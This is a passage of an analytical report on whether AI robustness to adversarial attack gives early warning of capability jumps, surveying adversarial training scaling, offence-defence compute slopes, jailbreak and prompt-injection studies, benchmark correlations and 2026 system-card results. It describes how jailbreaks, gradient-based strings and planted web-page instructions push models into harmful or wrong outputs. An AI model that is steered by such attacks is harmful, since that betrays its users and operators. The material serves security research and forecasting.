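Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. Image classifiers and KataGo, by contrast, got worse at their normal tasks, though those tasks are much harder than spotting spam.

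Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example took more compute to process. Canale (2026) quantified this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* by reanalysing the data for eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the compute needed to push attack success below 10% scaled with model size to the power 0.60, and the number of examples needed scaled with size to the power −0.42. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute and 38% as many examples.

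Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times the compute, but the compute needed for defence grows more slowly. Defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This favours defenders, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest one in Canale's analysis only five, and their attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the defence compute for the small models, which would make its growth with model size look slower than it is. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimated exponent for this growth was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

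What the models learned matters more for the common-difficulty version of the claim. They might have learned the intended rule, which is to judge the email and ignore irrelevant text, or only to ignore gibberish at the end. Howe and colleagues tested this by moving the string. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

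Someone who knew that the string was irrelevant would ignore it anywhere in the prompt. Increasing model size seems to have brought the models closer to this intended rule, but not close enough to resist the same attack when the string was at the other end. Models trained only on random strings, a weak attack, also remained vulnerable to the stronger attack, which still succeeded 15% to 35% of the time in the best results from Canale's analysis.

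### The offence-defence slope

If attackers and defenders both keep spending more, who gains? Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach it against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales the points fall close to a line, which means that

A = k · D^s

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's, k sets the starting level, and s is the slope. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to spend 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much. (This 0.6 is unrelated to Canale's exponent, which compares models of different sizes.) The difference builds up:

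| Increase in defender's compute | Attacker's increase, s = 0.6 | Attacker's increase, s = 1 | Attacker's increase, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | 10 times | 16 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 1,000 times | 4,000 times |

At a slope of 1, the attacker has to match every increase in the defender's compute. If the slope is above 1, the attacker has to increase compute faster than the defender does, so a defender with enough compute could eventually make attacks require more than attackers have.

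For every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the slope was below 1, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered. But the curves for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more compute against them for the same defensive effort. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

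The starting level matters at least as much as the slope. Gleave said that defenders in these experiments had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. Suppose an attack initially needs 10,000 times less compute than the defence. Even with a favourable slope of 1.2, the defender would have to multiply its compute, D, by 10^20 to catch up, because the gap closes only as D^0.2. That is infeasible, so in practice defenders would need to shift the whole curve through larger models or better methods.

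However, comparing the defender's compute directly with the attacker's is a little unfair to the defender. The defender uses that compute once per model, while the attacker's figure is for a single input. An attacker who has to break a million separate inputs must repeat the computation a million times, unless one universal jailbreak works for all of them.

I would not apply these slopes to frontier models. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, and they used only the simplest kind of defence, with no filters or monitoring. They chose classification because every example has a definite right answer and because very small models can't do much else. Even so, no model reached 75% accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks before any attack. Someone seeking dangerous help from a chatbot can also use a whole conversation, and whether the chatbot's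 reply is dangerous is often a matter of judgement. The results apply most directly to the classifiers that companies use as filters.

### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Attacking a larger model takes more compute, partly because running it does. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) examines this in chat models by counting the computing operations that different jailbreaks use. One attack disguises a harmful request with ready-made templates. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The most compute-intensive attack uses the target's internal calculations, as in the previous study. Each attack had up to ten steps per request.

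The table shows results for Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The middle columns give the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion | Compute, 7 billion | Increase | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% → 97% |
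| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% → 94% |

The larger model was well protected against the compute-heavy attack but barely protected against the ones that need little compute. Much of the 20-fold increase in compute for the first attack comes from the model's size, because the attack runs the target more than a hundred times at every step. An attacker who can choose will use a template, so the least compute needed for a successful attack is more informative than an average over attacks. In this comparison, that minimum rose by less than a factor of three while the model grew roughly fifteenfold.

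Training had larger and more surprising effects than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Before any training as an assistant, the model complied with every request. After training on example conversations, it complied with 50% of requests that used templates. That figure rose to 67% after training on people's preferences, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check.

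The last stage of Tulu 3's training, like R1's training, is a step towards self-directed learning, so if the common-difficulty version were right, resistance should have improved or at least held steady there. It fell instead, which counts against that version, though Tulu 3 is only one model and its developers could presumably have mixed in more safety training.

Even training aimed at safety can help against one attack and hurt against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training:

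| Attack | Success, original model | Success, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| Uses model's internals | 36% | 67% |

The paper attributes the last result to the safety training's focus on attacks written in natural language. The success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do, since the attacks used only ten steps and none was adapted to a particular defence. The rates also depend on another language model's labels of which replies were harmful, and such labels are sometimes wrong.

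### Longer reasoning as a defence

Since late 2024, developers have had another way to use compute. A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and letting it write more usually improves its results on hard problems. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) that longer reasoning can also make a model more robust.

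In one test, Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models a mathematics problem, along with a marked passage that the models had to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage and tried to make the models give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model was reading. For many of these attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tell the model what type of attack to expect. The extra reasoning also improved ordinary performance, whereas many other defences reduce it.

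Forty people also tried to break o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five settings, around 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but attacks still succeeded at the highest setting.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help when the attacker could exploit an ambiguous rule. For example, an attacker can rewrite a harmful request as a general question whose answer would still serve the original purpose. Answering may not break the model's rules, so longer reasoning gives it no grounds to refuse. Attackers could also sometimes get a model to reason for less time, particularly the smaller o1-mini. Within most settings, cases with unusually long reasoning were easier to attack than typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in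 an unproductive loop.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one model ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found that the benefit reverses if an attacker only needs something bad to appear in the reasoning itself, because each additional token is another chance for that to happen. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In one model, the share of reasoning chains free of injected content fell from about 90% to under 20% as the reasoning got longer. This may be harmless if nobody sees the reasoning and nothing acts on it, but agents increasingly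 call tools while they reason.

Longer reasoning also does little against altered images. With images designed to fool another company's model, attacks on a version of o1 that can process images succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025, *Get RICH or Die Scaling*) think this is because a model can't use reasoning to resist an attack if it can't make sense of the attacked input. When they adversarially trained the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter model, longer reasoning helped much more. For an attacked picture of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and its answer was wrong.

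If McDonald and colleagues are right, reasoning multiplies whatever robustness training has already provided, and multiplying very little still gives very little.

Whether a reasoning model refuses a harmful request may be determined before it starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, predicted whether four open reasoning models would refuse, with 76% to 88% accuracy, using only each model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. No model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Three of the four tended to comply more with both, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both.

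This disagrees less with OpenAI's result than it seems to. An instruction to ignore a marked passage is clear, and a model can check its answer against it. Longer reasoning helps models apply a rule they have understood, but much of the difficulty with misuse is working out what a rule like "Don't help with anything harmful" requires.

### What moved the number?

Suppose a company reports that attacks on its new model succeed 20% of the time, down from 40% for the previous one. The company might have made the model larger, trained it on attacks like those in the test, or set it to reason for longer by default. A forecaster would draw a different conclusion from each explanation.

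If model size explains the improvement in robustness, the improvement is mostly a by-product of capability, and a capabilities score already reflects it. Improvement from targeted training mostly reflects how hard the company worked on that problem, and Tulu 3 shows that later training for other purposes can undo it. In either case, robustness would not have a reliable coefficient of its own in the regression from the start of this report.

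Reasoning time is the most promising of the three for the original claim. Training models to reason at length with reinforcement learning brought a large jump in capability. It also made them better at resisting some attacks without any adversarial training, which is roughly what the common-difficulty version predicts. But both improvements came from the same change, so the gain in robustness could not have given early warning of the jump in capability. OpenAI had already released o1-preview when its researchers measured the effect on robustness.

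Robustness is also an unstable indicator because it can vary with reasoning effort, which users or developers can change without changing the model. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in an environment designed to steer them away from the best purchase for the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and then stopped improving.

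Comparing models at the same effort removes this problem, and the trend is steep. At low effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all scored at the bottom of the scale, while GPT-5.5 scored 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7%. The scoring may explain some of this steepness, because it gives no credit for a nearly optimal purchase. Still, models could solve nearly all competition mathematics problems of the kind in the MATH benchmark before GPT-5 came out, so a forecaster watching this measure would have seen no sign of that jump in mathematical ability until well after it happened.

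## Benchmark correlations: which robustness tests merely measure general ability

If robustness is only a by-product of general capability, models that do well on capability tests should also do well on robustness tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for a wide range of safety tests. They worried that a company could make a model more capable and advertise the resulting rise in its "safety" benchmark score as progress in safety. The correlation also matters to forecasters, because a robustness score that only measures general capability can't improve a forecast.

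### From twelve benchmarks to one score

Ren and colleagues first measured each model's general ability as a single number. They tested 26 open chat models on 12 benchmarks covering exam questions, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and similar skills. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. Then they calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the 12 results that spreads the models out as widely as possible. A model's total under those weights is its capabilities score. Scores ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

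This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. That is about what one would expect from how well the benchmarks agree with each other. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would capture a share of

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

With an average correlation of 0.675 between the 12 benchmarks, the formula gives a share of 70.2%. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, the share would have been a twelfth, or about 8%. "General ability" here therefore means only that models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

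To compare the capabilities score with a safety test, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the models on each measure and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Capabilities score | Fixed hard questions answered | Jailbreaks resisted |
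|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 (1) | 78% (1) | 35% (5) |
| B | 3.0 (2) | 70% (3) | 75% (1) |
| C | 1.0 (3) | 72% (2) | 55% (3) |
| D | −2.0 (4) | 51% (4) | 50% (4) |
| E | −6.5 (5) | 38% (5) | 60% (2) |

On the hard questions, only B and C swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreaks, Σd² is 16 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 9 = 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Ren and colleagues would report these correlations as 90% and −30%.

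Both correlations depend only on the order of the models' scores, so they would stay the same if model A's capabilities score rose from 4.5 to 45. The method is therefore good at finding redundant tests but can't detect the sudden jumps that a forecaster worries about.

### Some robustness tests are ability tests

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models were more robust. For the image classifiers, capability means accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

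| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to fool older models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions, altered with stronger attacks on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
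| GCG | Strings found with the help of a model's internal calculations | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Pixel changes calculated to fool the classifier | −41.8% |

ANLI and ImageNet-A are hardly robustness tests any more. They are fixed sets of examples chosen because they defeated the models of the day, so for later models they are just hard tests. AdvGLUE shows this most clearly, because Ren and colleagues also tested models on the original, unaltered questions. Scores on those questions had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the attacks did nothing to separate robustness from ability. The attacks in AdvGLUE++, which targeted more recent models, separated the two slightly.

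An adaptive attack tailors its inputs to the model being tested instead of using a fixed set. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes overall, but the attacker only needs to find one that remains.

In RuLES, a set of 14 scenarios in which a model must follow stated rules, the correlation also fell as the tests became more adversarial. It was 41.6% when the test was straightforward and 16.1% when the user tried to mislead the model, for example by reinterpreting a rule.

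### What the jailbreak figures measure

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on static tests correlate with capability and scores on "dynamic" ones don't. But in their language results, both kinds of test were static. All three sets of jailbreaks were transferred attacks from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, so nobody searched for new attacks on each of the 26 models. Something else must explain why only one kind correlates with capability.

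I think the results differ mostly because the tests define success differently. A model has to reason correctly to pass ANLI, but even a weak model can pass a jailbreak test, either by refusing to give harmful help or by being unable to give it. The results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, fit this explanation. Their resistance to the human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with capability, and their resistance to harmful requests without a jailbreak still had a correlation of −65.5%. The weaker base models presumably scored as safer because they couldn't produce a useful answer. *ASPI* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of prompt injection.

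Transferred attacks can also change which model looks weakest. In the prompt-injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, people attacking live models succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts. When the organisers replayed a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks on every model, two others, including Qwen3 VL, did worse than Gemini. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A model's score on transferred attacks therefore depends partly on which models the attacks came from.

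The gradient attack on images is adaptive, but its correlation of −41.8% is largely due to the robustness tax again. Of the 64 classifiers that Ren and colleagues list for this test, 52 are versions of four network designs and differ mainly in the strength of the attacks used in their adversarial training. Comparing classifiers of different sizes with the same training could well give a positive correlation, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness improves with scale.

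The jailbreak correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 39%, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level, and only TAP's is. Many of the models also come from the same few families, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases. The safest reading is that jailbreak resistance had no strong positive relationship with capability in these models, which is enough to reject the by-product version for this kind of robustness.

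### Capability is the closer guide to danger

*Safetywashing* contains another set of results that bears directly on early warning. Ren and colleagues also gave the models a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They inverted its scores so that knowing less counted as safer. With the scores turned back round, hazardous knowledge rose with general capability in all three subjects:

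| Subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Training compute alone predicts the models' ranking by hazardous knowledge about as well as all 12 benchmark results combined.

Ren and colleagues don't report how jailbreak resistance correlates with hazardous knowledge, but their other figures limit what it can be. If two measures have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

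r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For biology and the human-written jailbreaks, r₁ is 0.875 and r₂ is −0.314, so the correlation between hazardous knowledge and robustness must lie between −0.73 and +0.18. The original claim requires greater robustness to be a sign of greater danger. Across these models, that relationship could be weakly positive at most, while the capabilities score had a correlation of 0.875 with hazardous knowledge.

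A model can know dangerous facts without being able to cause harm, and some of the agreement may come from the tests' similar format. But direct measurements of dangerous abilities show the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The strength of safeguards, however, varied from model to model.

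Capability also affects how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Some jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, for instance by forcing it to work in a cipher. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lose less of their ability this way. Even if two models had the same attack success rate, an attacker would gain much more from breaking the more capable one.

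### Do newer models change the picture?

Ren and colleagues studied open models from 2024 or earlier. The leading companies have since put much more work into safeguards, so the correlations they found might no longer hold.

In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition, sponsored by AISI and several AI companies, to attack agents built on 22 leading models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) compares the models' vulnerability with their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, without a matching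 gain in robustness.

In the later prompt-injection competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were again slightly harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

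*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, presents a similar result from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The correlation of −0.31 gives almost the same R² (0.096), so the two figures probably describe the same data and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Ten per cent is also a very rough estimate. With only 13 models, the 95% range for the correlation between capability and robustness runs from about −0.29 to +0.74, so capability could explain none of the variation or more than half of it. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models but took the GPQA scores from elsewhere, so the two measurements may come from different settings.

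The relationship seems to have changed direction. In the 2024 data, more capable chat models were, if anything, easier to jailbreak, but in the newer data they are slightly harder to attack. This may be because the companies with the most capable models now also spend the most on defending them. Davies attributes recent improvements mainly to effort and investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that look for harmful conversations, and has not seen evidence that smarter models are the main cause. If that is right, even the weak positive correlation in the newer data partly reflects how much companies spend on defense.

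General ability should help most when nobody is attacking and a model only has to cope with mistakes in its instructions. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving ten recent models professional and office tasks, then repeating each task after removing some information, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. Every model did worse, and the average loss was 22% of the original score on one set of tasks and 26% on the other.

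Even here, the relationship with capability was weak. The scores that Xu and colleagues published give rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.4, too low to be statistically significant with ten models. These pairs of models had similar capability but very different losses on the professional tasks:

| Model | Capability index | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% |
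| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% |

The losses come from only 25 tasks, each with 12 altered versions, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Robustness on one set of tasks barely predicted robustness on the other, which is a problem for the common-difficulty version because it assumes robustness is a single ability.

### Does robustness work itself raise capability?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust also makes it more capable. If it does, robustness research could cause capability gains, and progress in robustness might give some warning of them.

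Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, treats robustness and general capability as largely separable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mantas Mazeika argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability. *Safetywashing* cites training methods that made image models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. It also lists as "dubious" the argument that a superintelligent system would not be fooled by simple adversarial examples, so scaling will solve the problem. That argument is close to the by-product version of the claim.

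The AI researcher Alex Ray has called adversarial training mainly a capabilities booster. Training a model not to make the mistakes its researchers can see makes it better at its job. Ray also worries that this removes the visible problems and leaves the invisible ones. Ray suggests, as a "wild conjecture", that ordinary training removes normal errors but adds adversarial ones, and that adversarial training may remove some of those but add different ones.

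Ray's view fits the static tests. A team that trained its model on questions like ANLI's would be fixing reasoning mistakes, and ANLI scores are almost interchangeable with scores on an ordinary capability benchmark. The view fits poorly with the results for attacks designed for a particular model. If adversarial training mainly boosted capability, the adversarially trained image classifiers should have been more accurate on ordinary pictures, but they were less accurate. KataGo also became weaker at normal play after nine rounds of adversarial training. The best evidence for Ray's view comes from Howe and colleagues' language classifiers, whose accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, though on much easier tasks.

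Hendrycks's view fits the jailbreak results better, but "separable" is too generous for images and Go.

Correlations can't show how making a model more robust affects its capability, because they compare models that differ in many ways at once. Useful experiments make a copy of one model more robust, then test both on ordinary tasks. The KataGo study did roughly that, and its results give forecasters little reason to expect that an improvement in robustness will itself cause a jump in capability.

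### A snapshot can't show which came first

All of these correlations compare different models at about the same time, while an early warning depends on the order of events. Suppose three developers improve their models by 1, 2 and 3 capability points a quarter. In one imaginary world, each developer's robustness runs a year ahead of its capability, and in another it runs a year behind. After ten quarters, the scores would be:

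| Developer | Capability | Robustness, if a year ahead | Robustness, if a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Medium | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Fast | 30 | 42 | 18 |

Robustness and capability are 100% correlated in both worlds, but robustness gives a year's warning in the first and none in the second.

A low correlation doesn't rule out early warning either. If robustness jumped a year before capability, a developer partway through that year would rank high on robustness and low on capability, which would lower the correlation. The R² of 0.097 is therefore strong evidence against treating robustness as a stand-in for capability, but weak evidence about whether it improves first.

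The low correlation would at least make any lead robustness has over capability easier to measure. A correlation of 0.31 makes the uncertainty about what robustness adds to a forecast only about 5% larger than it would be with no correlation. But forecasters lack a series of measurements over time in which attackers of similar skill make a similar effort against each new generation of models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares models of different ages under attacks from the same competition. Newer models were more capable but little more robust. Robustness therefore seems to lag capability rather than lead it, although a single competition can't show what happened to capability afterwards.

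## Frontier safeguards, 2023 to 2026: did robustness move first?

To test whether robustness improves first, forecasters need dated measurements of both robustness and dangerous ability in leading models. The dangerous ability with the fullest record is carrying out cyberattacks, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested since late 2023. Robustness figures come from AISI's attempts to break safeguards and from *system cards*, the reports developers publish with new models.

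The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

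AISI's cyber tasks have four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Apprentice-level tasks suit people with less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and uses these estimates to work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, it had estimated that the length for the best models doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

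Most of the prompt-injection figures below come from Anthropic's system cards. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises those for Claude Mythos Preview, and the rest come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The last two are the same underlying model, offered with stronger safeguards as Fable and weaker ones as Mythos. The Firefox test measures whether a model can turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into a working attack.

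| Date | Robustness | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | | Under 9% of apprentice-level tasks completed |
| 2024–2025 | Expert time to a universal jailbreak rises from 10 minutes to over 7 hours | 50% of apprentice-level tasks; first success at expert level |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6: 17.8% of single injection attempts succeed on graphical interfaces | Estimated doubling time falls from 8 to 4.7 months |
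| April 2026 | Mythos Preview: 0.1% of single attempts succeed in an outside test, against about 18% for Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview far exceeds the trend, and GPT-5.5 soon follows |
| June 2026 | Fable 5: 6.5% success within 15 attempts | Mythos 5: working attack in 88% of Firefox trials |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 1.0% on the same test | Mythos 5.1: 98% of Firefox trials |

The February and April injection figures come from different tests, and the June and September figures from a third.

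### The jump of April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. AISI's results support the description. If Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes had doubled every 8 months, it would have reached 45 minutes after a year, or about an hour and a half at the faster rate. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take experts 8 hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and solved five of the six every time.

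AISI can't tell whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. The test had only six long tasks, and both models were close to the most it could measure.

AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small, undefended networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes them: a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the control system attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

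As in the earlier 20-step example, a sudden rise in completed attacks can come from steady gains in reliability. The average number of steps completed, which AISI also tracks, can show that progress well before a model finishes the whole attack.

The evidence on robustness in March 2026 was mixed and did not clearly point to a capability jump in April. Universal jailbreaks for biological misuse had become much harder to find in at least one model. But in February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in a limited coding test, but on graphical interfaces an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

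The big fall in prompt-injection success came with Mythos Preview itself. Once evaluators could test that model's robustness, they could also test its hacking ability directly, so a useful warning would have had to come from an earlier model.

Jailbreak time rose before the jump in capability, but that is weak evidence that the two are connected. There are many robustness measures, and companies are trying to improve most of them. If each of five measures had an independent 50% chance of improving in the year before a jump, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did.

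AISI's capability estimates gave a better warning, because the doubling time had already shortened by February. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimates that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Neither trend predicted the size of the April jump. AISI's February estimate was also internal, so the public learned of it only after the jump.

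### Later releases

The simultaneous improvement in April fits the common-difficulty version of the claim, in which robustness and capability arrive together, but later releases fit it less well.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. Public access to a model of this class jumped in June without a matching jump in capability, so the sharp improvement in robustness in April was not an early sign of a second leap.

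The September release brought steady progress. The Firefox score rose from 88% to 98%, though it had little room to rise. In a harder test, models must find an unknown flaw in fully patched software and turn it into an attack. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's September card also covers Opus 5, which came out between the two:

| Model | Firefox trials with a working attack | Fixed injections: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: success per attempt |
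|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 52% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 88% | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 98% | 1.0% | 9.3% |

The fixed injections are 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on several models. The last column uses an attacker program that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, without the extra filters that Anthropic uses to detect injections.

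Fable 5.1 looks more than six times as robust as Fable 5 against the fixed attacks, but the two are almost equal against the trained attacker. Opus 5 resisted the trained attacker much better than either, although it was much worse at building attacks. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper and less capable line of models, did best, with the attacker succeeding only 0.3% of the time. In this comparison, a forecaster who judged hacking ability by resistance to the trained attacker would have ranked the models badly.

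Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports cyber results equal to or better than those of Mythos 5.1, and results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. Whether robustness improved therefore depended on where the malicious text appeared.

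The September comparison with other developers is also evidence against a close link between robustness and capability. Within 15 attempts, the fixed attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. GPT-5.5 had broken AISI's trend within weeks of Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's competitors should have been far behind in hacking if the gap in robustness reflected ability.

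Part of the gap may come from differences in test conditions. Anthropic's models ran with some of their safeguards on, and Gray Swan may have tested the others with different protections.

### When the test changes

A change of test can affect measured robustness more than a change of model. Digital Applied (2026) gives Fable 5's figure from the June card as 0.41%, for adaptive injections in coding with 200 attempts per scenario. On a similar test with the same number of attempts, the September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5 and 9.26% for Fable 5.1. A forecaster who compared Fable 5's June figure with Fable 5.1's September figure would have reported a collapse in robustness, even though the newer model did slightly better within the September card.

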